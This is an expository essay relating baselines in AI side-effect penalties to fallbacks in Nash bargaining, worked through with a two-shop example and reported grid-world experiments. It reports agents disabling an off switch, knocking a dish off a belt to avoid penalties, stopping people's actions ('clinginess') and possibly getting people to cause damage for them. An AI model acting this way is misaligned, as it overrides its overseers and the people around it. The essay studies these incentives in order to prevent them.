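# Baselines in AI impact measures and fallbacks in bargaining: what each choice implies for a no-worse-off guarantee

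## The fallback in a bargain and the baseline in an impact measure

An AI system can act for several people or organisations at once, as when two firms share a planning tool or a family shares an assistant. The people or organisations it acts for are its principals. Whoever offers the system may promise that no principal will end up worse off for taking part. This promise is a no-worse-off guarantee, and economists call the condition individual rationality. The guarantee has no definite meaning until someone sets the level from which each principal's gains and losses are measured. That level is the principal's fallback, which is what the principal would get without an agreement.

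For an AI that has been running for some time, at least three fallbacks look reasonable: how well off the principal was when the AI began, how well off the principal would be today had the AI never acted, and how the principal would fare if the AI stopped now. These agree on the first day but later diverge, sometimes widely, and a guarantee that the principal will be no worse off can then mean three different things.

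An impact measure penalizes an AI's reward according to how far the AI moves the world from a reference state, called the baseline. Researchers choosing a baseline have met the same options that arise in choosing a fallback for a bargain. Through arguments and experiments in small simulated worlds, they have found a characteristic fault in each of the obvious choices. Whether fallbacks share those faults depends on how similar comparison with a fallback is to comparison with a baseline, so both comparisons should be stated exactly.

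### What the bargainers get if they fail to agree

The standard model of bargaining comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Two people can collaborate to mutual benefit in more than one way, and each values outcomes on a numerical scale of utility. Each possible agreement is then a point whose coordinates are the two people's utilities. Nash assumed that the set of these points is closed, bounded, and convex. It is convex because the two can reach any point between two agreements by letting a lottery choose between them. Nash set the zero of both scales at the point the two expect if they do not cooperate. This is now usually called the disagreement point, and its coordinates are the two fallbacks.

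Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, wrote the problem as a pair (S, s), with S for the set of payoffs and s for the disagreement point. The no-worse-off guarantee is then the condition that the agreement be at least as good as s for each person. It sounds mild, but it does a good deal of work in the theory. Nash had derived his solution from four conditions:

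- no other available agreement is better for both people;
- people in symmetrical positions get equal utilities;
- striking out options that the two would not have chosen changes nothing;
- a change in the units of utility changes nothing either.

Roth proved that the first condition can be replaced by a slightly stronger guarantee, that both people must gain something. The solution is still the agreement that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over their fallbacks.

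In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, together worth 8 to Bill, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife worth 20 to him. Jack gives up things worth 4 to him for things worth 9. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60, and no other swap yields a larger product. The fallback is clear here, because each keeps his own goods if they don't trade.

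Money makes the division simpler still. Suppose the two can pay each other and each values money in proportion to its amount. Nash's solution then gives both the same money profit. Write V for the total they can earn together, and d₁ and d₂ for the fallbacks. The surplus, which is what remains after each has received the fallback, is V − d₁ − d₂, and the first person's share is

x₁ = d₁ + (V − d₁ − d₂) / 2.

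The formula for the second person's share is the same with the indices exchanged. The product to maximize is (x₁ − d₁)(V − x₁ − d₂), whose factors are the two people's gains over their fallbacks. These gains always add up to the surplus, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so each person gains half the surplus. Miklánek, in lecture slides on game theory, calls this the "split the difference" rule. With n principals, each gets their fallback plus 1/n of the surplus.

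The formula rearranges to x₁ = V/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2. An extra unit of fallback therefore gives its owner half a unit more and the other person half a unit less, even if the total has not changed. Each person can gain by improving their own fallback or damaging the other's. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor concludes that someone who acquires a way to hurt a counterpart can ask for $500 not to use it if the counterpart would pay $1,000 to avoid the harm.

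Nash's 1950 model excludes threats by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the treatment to situations in which threats play a role. An AI that already works for both parties fits the 1950 model badly even without threats, because it affects both of them every day, including what they would have without it. Nash's theory takes the disagreement point as an input, and none of his conditions helps anyone find it.

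Roth describes s both as the "status quo" and as the payoff in the absence of any agreement. These are the same for Bill and Jack, but if four years pass, the outcome without an agreement may be far from the initial status quo.

### A price on disturbing the world

AI safety researchers proposed impact measures because nobody can write down everything an AI should leave alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose only reward is for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and the list has no obvious end. Amodei and colleagues discuss a general penalty on change to the environment as one remedy. They expect side effects to be bad on average, because such effects disturb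 a state of affairs that may already reflect what people want.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea as U = u − μR, where u is the utility from the task, R measures the impact and μ is a weight. They wanted u to have an upper limit and R to have none, so that the AI could not accept a very large impact in exchange for a very large success.

The notation that suits a comparison with fallbacks best is that of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Time runs in steps. At step t the world is in state sₜ, the AI takes action aₜ, and the world moves to sₜ₊₁. For this the AI receives

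r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the reward for the task and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline state into a number, and β sets the penalty per unit of deviation. Krakovna and colleagues want β to be high enough that the AI walks around a vase blocking its shortest path, since the detour is minor, but low enough that it still breaks eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

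*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a small grid world based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who smashed a vat to save a child who had fallen in. In one version, a person is trapped in a vat. An agent with a task reward and a side-effect penalty left 99.7% of the vats whole and rescued the person in only 0.3% of cases, because the penalty put no value on the rescue. When Tong and colleagues added a separate incentive to help others, the rescue rate rose to 99.8% and almost no vats stayed whole.

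*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same basic form. It defines an action's utility as its outcome minus β times a harm rate, where harm is measured relative to a reference action. One of its examples is surgery for early-stage patients, which may leave some of them with complications that a less invasive treatment would have avoided.

Several of the baselines need a "do nothing" action, or noop, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as the AI being off for that step. In a grid world, noop is just another action the AI can take, but elsewhere it is much less clear what noop would do, as Krakovna granted on the podcast AXRP.

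### Three baselines

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the baseline as a function b(s₀, sₜ₋₁, t) of the starting state, the previous state and the time. The three main proposals differ in which of these inputs they use.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, s′ₜ = s₀, which means the AI compares the current world with the world as it was when the AI began. This requires a record of the past but no forecast. Amodei and colleagues called it "very naive" because an AI penalized for the world's distance from s₀ has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause, a fault known as interference.

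The initial inaction baseline is s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the world as it would be now had the AI done nothing since the start. The number in brackets is how many steps the AI acts for before it goes idle, which here is zero. Armstrong and Levinstein introduced a slightly different version, which compares against a world where the AI never turns on. To give that world a real probability, they imagined the start signal running along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Krakovna and colleagues instead use an AI that takes the noop action at every step. The known problem with this baseline is offsetting, where the AI may undo effects of its own earlier actions to return to the baseline.

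*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a "baseline value" as the value, by the designer's own preferences, of the course of events without any AI, and counts performance below it as detrimental. This is very close to a no-worse-off test for a single principal, with the fallback at "had the AI never acted". It concerns how good the world is for someone, whereas an impact measure may concern only how different the world is.

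In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed the third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾. This is the state that would have resulted if the AI had acted as it did for t − 1 steps and then done nothing in the last one, so comparing the actual state with it isolates the effect of the AI's latest action. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the AI puts a vase on a conveyor belt, for example, the vase may break only after the step is over. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare inaction rollouts, which forecast what would follow from the actual state and from the baseline state if the AI did nothing from then on.

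*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a future inaction baseline, which is the world in which the AI takes no further actions. This is the nearest counterpart in the impact literature to a fallback of "if the AI stopped now". The principal's stop-now value is what the principal would get from now on if the AI stopped. This value can fall because the principal has come to rely on the AI, and "dependence" means a fall of this kind.

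Turner and colleagues connect each baseline with an assumption about why the world is a good place to pursue the right objective. For the starting state, the assumption is that the world was well arranged at the outset; for initial inaction, that processes already under way would have arranged it well; and for the stepwise version, that such processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the AI does. Applied to a principal's income, the baselines become three views of what the principal has a claim to: the income they had on the first day, the income they were on course for, or the income they could get alone today. None of these views seems absurd, and the disagreement between them is partly moral.

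### Two shops and one AI

An invented example shows the differences. Shops A and B share an AI that does their ordering and pricing. At the start, A earned 10 a year. If the AI had never acted, A would have kept learning the trade and earned 10, 11, 12 and 13 in years 1 to 4. While the AI is working, A's skills decline, so the later the AI stops, the less A can earn without it. B would earn 10 a year in every case. The table shows A's yearly income without the AI, with a dash for each year the AI was still working.

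| The AI stops just before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 (it never acts) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Year 2 | – | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Year 3 | – | – | 7 | 7 |
| Year 4 | – | – | – | 5 |

The starting-state baseline sets A's fallback at 10 in every year. The initial inaction baseline uses the top row, and the stepwise baseline uses the diagonal (10, 9, 7, 5). The four figures on the diagonal come from four different histories, so no single course of events would give A that sequence. Each row, read from left to right, is also an inaction rollout, the forecast for A from the moment the AI stops.

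The promise "A is no worse off in year 4" means that A earns at least 10 under the first baseline, at least 13 under the second and at least 5 under the third. If A earns 11 with the AI, the promise holds under the first and third baselines but fails under the second. If A earns 8, it holds only under the third, even though A is poorer than on the day the AI arrived.

The three figures also differ in how they can be known. The 10 is in A's books. The shops could find the 5 by stopping the AI, at some cost. The 13 can only be estimated, perhaps from similar shops that never had an AI, because it belongs to a past that did not happen. Naiff and Goel draw this distinction for baselines in general. A baseline of never having acted requires counterfactual reasoning about the past, while a baseline of not acting in future requires only causal reasoning about what comes next. Bargaining theory has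 a similar problem. A commenter on Diffractor's post suggested that the disagreement point should be whatever really happens when talks break down, but conceded that people who reach agreement never find out what that would have been.

Finally, suppose that the shops pool their income in year 4 and divide the total V by the equal-gains formula. B's fallback is 10 throughout, so A's share is V/2 with the starting-state fallback, V/2 + 1.5 with the initial inaction fallback and V/2 − 2.5 with the stepwise fallback. Switching from the initial inaction fallback to the stepwise one therefore moves 4 a year from A to B, even though B's own fallback stays the same. The choice of baseline also determines whether any division can keep the promise to both shops. The total must be at least 20 with the starting-state baseline, 23 with the initial inaction baseline and 15 with the stepwise baseline. A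 joint income of 18, which is 2 less than the shops earned before they had the AI, is enough only with the stepwise baseline.

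## How far a no-worse-off guarantee is an impact measure

To check the promise to shops A and B, one subtracts what each shop earns from its fallback and looks for a shortfall. One family of impact measures works by the same subtraction. Krakovna and colleagues call its members value-difference measures and give their general form as

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)).

Here s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline state. Each x is one of the "sources of value", which can be anything that assigns a number to each state. Vₓ(s) is the value of s according to source x, wₓ is that source's weight, and f turns each difference in value into a penalty.

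With f(z) = max(z, 0), the measure is one-sided, meaning it penalizes losses of value relative to the baseline but ignores gains. With f(z) = |z|, it is two-sided and penalizes both. Either f can be used with any list of sources.

A search of research preprints found no work that directly compares impact-measure baselines with the fallbacks of bargaining theory. The correspondence below is therefore a new argument and depends on its own reasoning, not on earlier results. The closest work is *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which treats the training of a fair prediction model as a bargain between groups of people. The disagreement point is each group's result under a baseline model, so a group that does worse than it would under that model falls below its fallback.

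### A zero penalty means a kept promise

Let the sources of value be the principals, one source for each. Vᵢ(s) is then how well off principal i is in the actual state. Vᵢ(s′) is how well off the same principal would be in the baseline state, and this is i's fallback. Give every principal a positive weight and use the one-sided f. The penalty becomes

Σᵢ wᵢ · max(Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s), 0).

A principal who has at least the fallback adds nothing to this sum, and a principal who has less adds a positive amount. The sum is therefore zero exactly when every principal has at least the fallback, which is what the no-worse-off guarantee requires.

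f has to set negative differences to zero before they are added, because otherwise one party's gain could offset another's loss. Suppose that in year 4 A earns 8 and B earns 22, and that both fallbacks are 10. With weights of 1, A adds 2 and B adds nothing, so the penalty is 2. If f left the differences as they were, B would add −12 and the total would be −10, even though A earns less than its fallback.

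The two-sided measure, by contrast, is zero only when each principal gets exactly the fallback, which leaves no surplus. If both shops earn 15, the two-sided penalty is 10, the same as if both earned 5. Lindner and colleagues describe a related fault in an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of its waste. The AI has a reason to pick the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would release only harmless oxygen. An AI that found a free way to capture carbon dioxide would have a reason not to use it. Lindner and colleagues want deviation measures to reflect whether an effect is good or bad, but they consider how to specify this an open question. Tong and colleagues took a step in that direction by penalizing only actions whose effects are worse than those of doing nothing.

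### The AI's abilities and the principals' welfare

Two-sided measures are still useful. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the AI could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the initial inaction baseline, the AI disabled the switch under the one-sided versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under the two-sided versions. Disabling the switch increases what the AI can do, and one-sided measures don't penalize increases.

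Relative reachability takes every state x as a source of value and sets Vₓ(s) to how easily the AI can get from s to x. Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues introduced, takes a set of reward functions as its sources and sets each value to the most reward the AI could collect. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) points out that such measures consider only how the AI's actions affect its own future abilities. A rise in an AI's abilities can be as worrying as a fall, whereas a shop hopes its income will rise.

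The AI's ability to reach states and A's welfare can vary independently. Suppose the AI could raise A's income to 13 at any moment but keeps it at 8. No state has become harder for the AI to reach, so relative reachability shows no loss, yet A is below two of its three possible fallbacks. Now suppose the AI gives up its access to A's bank account. Many states become harder for it to reach, so the penalty rises, but A may have lost nothing. The guarantee therefore matches the general formula, but the formula's two best-known members measure the AI's ability rather than A's welfare.

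Designers can measure an AI's own ability without listing everything that people care about, but a no-worse-off guarantee concerns welfare, so it needs a value function for every principal. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use other people's value functions but acknowledge that they have not addressed how to obtain realistic ones.

### A reward that counts other people's losses

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues came closest to building the measure that the correspondence calls for. In their basic set-up an AI finishes its task first, and others then act in the world it leaves behind. The AI has a list of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). A value function gives the total reward that someone can expect from a given state onward. On reaching a final state s_end, the AI receives its task reward plus a bonus, which is, leaving out a discount factor,

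α₂ · Σ P(V) · min(V(s_end), V(s₀)).

The weight α₂ is a "caring coefficient", and at α₂ = 0 the AI is oblivious to everyone else. A later paper by the same four researchers, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), restates the formula for systems that serve people with diverse values and labels it "penalize negative change". Its example is a robot chef in a student kitchen, which should not finish the milk if others may need some later.

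Among policies that finish the task, a larger bonus means a smaller one-sided value-difference penalty, provided the penalty uses the starting state as its baseline and the probabilities as weights. This follows from the identity min(a, b) = b − max(b − a, 0), which makes each term of the bonus equal to V(s₀) minus the shortfall from V(s₀). The AI can't change V(s₀), so the bonus differs between these policies only through the weighted sum of shortfalls, which is the penalty.

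The words "that finish the task" matter because the AI collects the bonus only at the end, so if the bonus is negative, the AI may do better by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved, for a simpler bonus without the minimum, that the best policy finishes if every step has a negative reward, future rewards count in full, and some policy is certain to reach an end.

One party's gain cannot cancel another's loss, because the minimum caps each party's contribution at its starting value before the AI adds up the contributions. In one example, several agents enter a grid at different points, and each wants to play with a doll, with a penalty of 1 per step. If the first agent's bonus is the average of the others' values, the first agent moves the doll closer to most of them. If the bonus depends only on the worst-off agent, the first agent puts the doll where the furthest agent's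 walk is as short as possible. With the capped bonus, the first agent leaves the doll where it is, since moving it would make one of the others worse off.

This protection applies to each value function V. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues allow a V to stand for a separate agent, an aggregate of several agents or one guess about what a single agent wants. If one V is the joint income of both shops, B's gain offsets A's loss inside V, before the cap is applied. A guarantee to each principal therefore needs at least one separate value function for each.

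Good and bad effects still offset each other within a single V. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede that the best policy may include harmful side effects together with "just enough good to counterbalance them". Suppose V adds up A's income over four years. Without the AI, A would have earned 10, 11, 12 and 13, a total of 46. If the AI brings A 20 in the first year and 9 in each of the other three, the total is 47 and the shortfall is zero, even though A is behind by 2, 3 and 4 in those three years. A shop owner with savings may not mind, but one with rent to pay every year could have to close before the four years are over. The guarantee therefore has to state the period it covers as well as the baseline.

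The example also shows that a "starting-state" baseline can contain a forecast. V(s₀) is a forecast made on the first day, so it includes the growth A was on course for. It is 46, whereas four years at the opening income would total 40.

### Losses that vanish in an average

Averaging over chance outcomes can hide a loss as easily as time can. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment and 50% without, so on average patients gain equally from both. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it, whereas treatment 1 kills nobody who would have lived untreated.

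Richens and colleagues define harm as the amount by which a person would have been better off under a default action, or zero if they would not have been. They apply this cut at zero, which the penalty also uses, to each possible outcome before averaging. They prove that the average gain over the default equals the average benefit minus the average harm. Both treatments have an average gain of 0.3, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. A guarantee that no principal will be worse off in expectation limits only this difference, so it can hold while the AI does serious harm to some of the people it serves.

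The stricter promise is harder to verify. A hospital's statistics show how many treated patients died, but not which of them would have lived untreated, and Richens and colleagues show that estimating this requires a causal model. The estimate also depends on what each treatment is compared with. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to taking the untreated outcome as the default and to comparing each treatment only with no treatment. They compare all three options with one another and find that treatment 2 harms 20% of patients and that treatment 1, which is harmless when compared only with no treatment, harms 16%.

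### A price and a prohibition

The penalty is zero exactly when the promise is kept, but an AI with the penalty in its reward will accept a penalty above zero whenever the gain in task reward is larger. Suppose the task reward is the shops' joint income and the fallbacks are 13 for A and 10 for B. Under one plan, A earns 13 and B earns 11. Under another, A earns 9 and B earns 20, which raises the joint income by 5 but leaves A 4 below its fallback. With a penalty of β per unit of shortfall, the AI breaks the promise if 5 is more than 4β, so any β above 1.25 protects A. If B earned 40 under the second plan, β would have to exceed 6.25. No fixed β is high enough for every plan unless the task reward has an upper limit, a condition Armstrong and Levinstein insisted on.

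Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found such thresholds in a small grid world. Two agents each have to make a box in a factory that has only one key. The first agent's reward includes α₂ times the second agent's reward, in this case without a cap. When α₂ is below 1/90 (about 0.011), the first agent walks off with the key, which saves it one step and leaves the second agent with −123 instead of −33. The threshold is the first agent's saving divided by the second agent's loss. The first agent lets the second go ahead only when α₂ exceeds 1. The second agent then gets −25, presumably what it would have had with the grid to itself. If so, a no-worse-off guarantee against the baseline "had the AI never acted" would need an AI that gives the other agent's reward more weight than its own.

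Krakovna and colleagues deliberately chose a penalty over a constraint. A constraint never to make the starting state unreachable would forbid making an omelette, however much anyone wanted one, because the broken eggs could not be restored. That reasoning suits a robot whose designer cannot say in advance which changes are acceptable, but it suits a promise much less, because someone who accepts a promise relies on its holding even when the promiser would gain by breaking it. *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (2021) describes the no-harm principle of classical liberalism as a constraint of this kind. People who hold it follow the rule first and pursue their other preferences within it, rather than weighing others' payoffs against their own.

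Mathematically, a penalty and a constraint are closer than this suggests. Lindner and colleagues note that the weight of an impact penalty can serve as a Lagrange multiplier, meaning that at the right weight, the best plan under the penalty is also the best plan under a constraint. Such a weight may well exist for the two shops in any given year. But the designer has to know the available plans to find it, and in the example it rose from 1.25 to 6.25 when one figure in one plan changed. In practice, designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the AI does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can take the AI from doing nothing to doing something unsafe.

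Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the fixed weight with one that adjusts during use. Their penalty for action a in state s is two-sided:

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

Each qᵢ is an overseer's score for an action, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. After every action, the AI observes a loss between 0 and 1. The weight on the penalty goes up if the loss is above a target α and down if it is below. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n actions is at most α + C/n, where C depends on the initial weight, the size of the adjustments and the weight at which the AI would always choose a₀. For example, with α = 0.05 and C = 11, the bound is 0.16 after 100 actions and 0.06 after 1,100. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary picks, but it assumes that a₀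 never causes a loss.

If we count a loss of 1 whenever some principal falls below the fallback, the theorem limits how often this happens in the long run. It does not limit how far the principal falls, and A could be the one who falls every time. The assumption about a₀ is also doubtful for a shop that has come to depend on the AI, since doing nothing may hurt it.

A constraint may be impossible to satisfy. If the shops have 18 to divide and both fallbacks are 10, every division leaves at least one shop below its fallback, and the constraint gives no way to choose among them. *Maximin Relative Improvement* needs a special condition to rule out the same situation, in which every available model harms at least one group relative to the baseline. A penalty can still rank the divisions by their total shortfall, which is 2 if each shop gets 9 and 6 if A gets 4 and B gets 14. In a model of an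 antipsychotic drug by Richens and colleagues, patients' responses vary so much that any dose will harm someone, so a ban on all harm would leave everybody untreated. Penalizing harm instead leads to a dose somewhat lower than the most effective one, which cuts the harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%.

But ranking failures by the size of their penalties makes the result depend on the weights wᵢ and the units of each person's utility, neither of which affects whether a penalty is zero. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales and that suitable weights may be hard to find. Even with a common scale, a sum can miss how harm is distributed. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000 by the same amount, and observe that people judge them quite differently if one policy's victims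 all come from a poor minority and the other's are random. It seems best to treat the guarantee as a constraint wherever some plan can satisfy it, and to use a penalty to choose between plans only when none can.

The designer also has to impose the constraint explicitly, because efficiency does not guarantee it. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) studies an AI shared by two parties that aims for outcomes where neither party can do better without the other doing worse. Some of those outcomes may still leave one party worse off than its best alternative to an agreement, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem.

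### What the fallback does above the floor

Marklund and colleagues observe that research on side effects uses a baseline as a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behaviour, not as a value for judging performance. The no-worse-off guarantee uses a fallback in much the same way, as a floor. In a bargain, the fallbacks also determine how much each party gets once the total is large enough for everyone to clear that floor.

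Suppose the shops have 30 to divide in year 4, which is more than enough to satisfy the guarantee under any of the three baselines. Splitting the surplus equally gives these results:

| Baseline for the fallbacks | Fallbacks of A and B | Surplus | A receives | B receives | A compared with never having had the AI (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10 and 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | +2 |
| Initial inaction | 13 and 10 | 7 | 16.5 | 13.5 | +3.5 |
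| Stepwise inaction | 5 and 10 | 15 | 12.5 | 17.5 | −0.5 |

The guarantee alone would allow many other divisions. If both fallbacks are 10, A could receive anything from 10 to 20. If A's fallback is 13 instead, the range is 13 to 20, and if it is 5, the range is 5 to 20. The equal split gives A the midpoint of the range, so A's share changes whenever either end moves, however far the shops are above their fallbacks.

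In the last row, A is 7.5 above its fallback, and the one-sided penalty under the stepwise baseline is zero. Yet A receives 12.5, less than the 13 it would have earned if the AI had never existed. The shops' joint income is 30, up from 23 without the AI, and B receives the whole increase plus the 0.5 that A loses. An AI could therefore keep its promise to A every year, as measured by the stepwise baseline, and still leave A worse off for having accepted the service.

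The equal split does not cause this. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) derives payments between participants that add up to zero and give each participant the baseline payoff plus a chosen fraction of the surplus. If A takes in 12 of the 30 and B takes in 18, equal fractions mean that B pays A 3 with the starting-state fallbacks, 4.5 with the initial inaction fallbacks and 0.5 with the stepwise ones. Other fractions would change these amounts, but every payment would still depend on the baseline.

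The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same three divisions. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes it as keeping the parties' gains in proportion to the best gains they could have achieved. Each party could gain at most the whole surplus while the other keeps its fallback, so their gains are equal again. Nash's convention of setting both scales to zero at the disagreement point is harmless when everyone agrees where that point is, but here it would obscure the fallback value that determines the division.

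An error in the baseline therefore has different consequences in the two settings. Suppose A would have earned 13 without the AI, but someone estimates 15. If A is earning 20, a one-sided impact penalty is zero with either figure, so the error changes nothing. In the bargain over 30, the same error raises A's share from 16.5 to 17.5 and lowers B's by 1.

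## Fallbacks fixed at the starting state, and the incentive to interfere

Nobody has to estimate what A earned on the first day, so a fallback fixed at that amount avoids the kind of error that moved 1 from B to A in the last example. But the world keeps changing after the first day, and many of the changes have nothing to do with the AI. Turner and colleagues note that a penalty measured from the starting state can include even the movement of a clock's hands.

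At each step the AI receives a penalty of β · d(sₜ₊₁; s₀). The penalty depends on the state of the world and not on who caused it, so it is the same whether a customer eats a dish or the AI throws it away. The AI therefore has an incentive to stop the customer from eating whenever doing so reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the task reward, even though nobody asked it to guard the dish.

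### A dish on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested for this behaviour in a small grid world called Sushi. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action the agent takes, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. If it steps into the dish's square on the way, it knocks the dish off the belt. The route that does this and the route that avoids it take the same number of steps, so interfering doesn't reduce the agent's reward, and even a small penalty can determine which route it takes.

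The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state. Over 9,000 episodes, the share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to zero, and the agent then played 1,000 more episodes without any. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average over the last 100 episodes. They scored the agent on what its designer wanted, which the agent could not observe, and rescaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant interference. They used the same procedure in their other grid worlds.

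Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it gained nothing by moving the dish and usually left it alone. The starting-state penalty therefore made the agent less safe than no penalty did, and better tuning was unlikely to help, since each score came from the best of eight weights. Using a one-sided rather than a two-sided measure made little difference, so a no-worse-off guarantee can't avoid the problem just by ignoring gains.

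With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability penalizes the agent for each state it could reach at the start but no longer can. Many of those states contain the dish, and the agent can reach none of them once someone has eaten it. Knocking the dish off the belt keeps many of them within reach, so the agent has an incentive to do it.

A third measure, unreachability, did not lead to interference even with the starting-state baseline. It equals 1 − R(sₜ; s₀), where R(sₜ; s₀) is how easily the agent can return from the current state to the starting state. In Sushi the agent can never do this, because it cannot return both the dish and itself to their starting positions. The penalty is therefore 1 at every step whatever happens to the dish, so it gives the agent no reason to save it. On AXRP, Krakovna called this an artifact of the grid world. If saving the dish had made the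 starting state reachable, unreachability would have rewarded saving it too.

A guarantee that depended only on whether A has its 10, and not on how far short A falls, would have a similar defect. If no plan could bring A up to 10, the AI would have no reason to prefer leaving A with 9 to leaving A with 2.

Turner and colleagues found interference in a separate grid world, where a pallet moves towards a person and the agent can block it. Their agent with a starting-state baseline stopped the pallet. It planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, so poor learning can't explain the result. Both teams used small worlds that isolate this behaviour, so the tests show that the incentive exists but don't measure how often a deployed system would act on it. Even so, other researchers accepted this objection to the starting-state baseline. Lindner and colleagues reported in 2021 that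 recent work mainly used the two inaction baselines, and Tong and colleagues rejected the starting state in 2025 because of the incentive to interfere.

The starting-state baseline assumes that things were well arranged at the outset. That is true of the restaurant in Sushi, but the arrangement is a process that ends with the customer eating, and the starting state, with the dish still on the belt, doesn't include that ending. Krakovna and colleagues expect the same problem with a method by Shah and colleagues that infers people's preferences from the starting state.

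### When other people's choices count as the AI's effects

Turner called a broader version of the problem "clinginess". An AI is clingy if it avoids having certain effects and also stops people from having them. According to his *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, this happens partly because impact measures treat people as objects in the environment. If anything people do can add to the penalty, the AI has a reason to take precautions against them that go far beyond its task.

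One remedy is to exclude people's decisions from the penalty. But then the AI can escape the penalty by getting people to do the damage for it. Turner asks how a rule could distinguish someone the AI forces to break a vase from someone who freely breaks it after the AI has moved it. He doubts that any concise rule can do this without a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

A commenter on the post questioned whether counting people's reactions would lead an AI to hold people still, since that would itself be a very large effect. The objection has some merit if the baseline is a world in which people go about their lives, but little if the baseline is the starting state, because a town where nobody does anything new stays very close to that state.

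### A filter for losses that would have happened anyway

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If it breaks a vase today, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow. They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a particular state. If the agent needs N steps to reach that state, the task has a value of γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The extra reward is proportional to the average of these values over all the tasks.

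Rewarding an agent for preserving options in this way also gives it an incentive to interfere. The paper shows this with an abstract two-state example, adapted here to the dish. Suppose one future task needs the dish uneaten and the other needs it eaten. While the dish is uneaten, the agent can do the first task at once and the second after one step, when the dish has been eaten. Once the dish is eaten, only the second task is possible. If the tasks have probabilities p and q, guarding the dish is worth p + γq and letting someone eat it is worth q. With γ = 0.99, guarding is worth more unless the second task is at least 100 times as likely as the first. Krakovna and colleagues expect empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over future states, to create the same incentive.

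The paper also defines the incentive to interfere exactly. An AI with no task should have no reason to depart from the default, such as doing nothing. The incentive exists if, with the task reward set to zero and only the extra reward left, some course of action earns more than the default.

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues added a baseline policy, which describes what the AI would do by default. The method runs this policy from the starting state for as many steps as the agent has acted, and then imagines a reference agent setting out on the future task from the resulting state. The real agent gets credit only when both have reached the goal, so if it arrives first, it has to wait. When nothing is left to chance, the credit for task i is

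min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)),

where s is the actual state and s′ is the state under the default policy. In the default course of events the person eats the sushi, so the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it. The credit for such a task is zero whatever the real agent does, and saving the dish gains it nothing.

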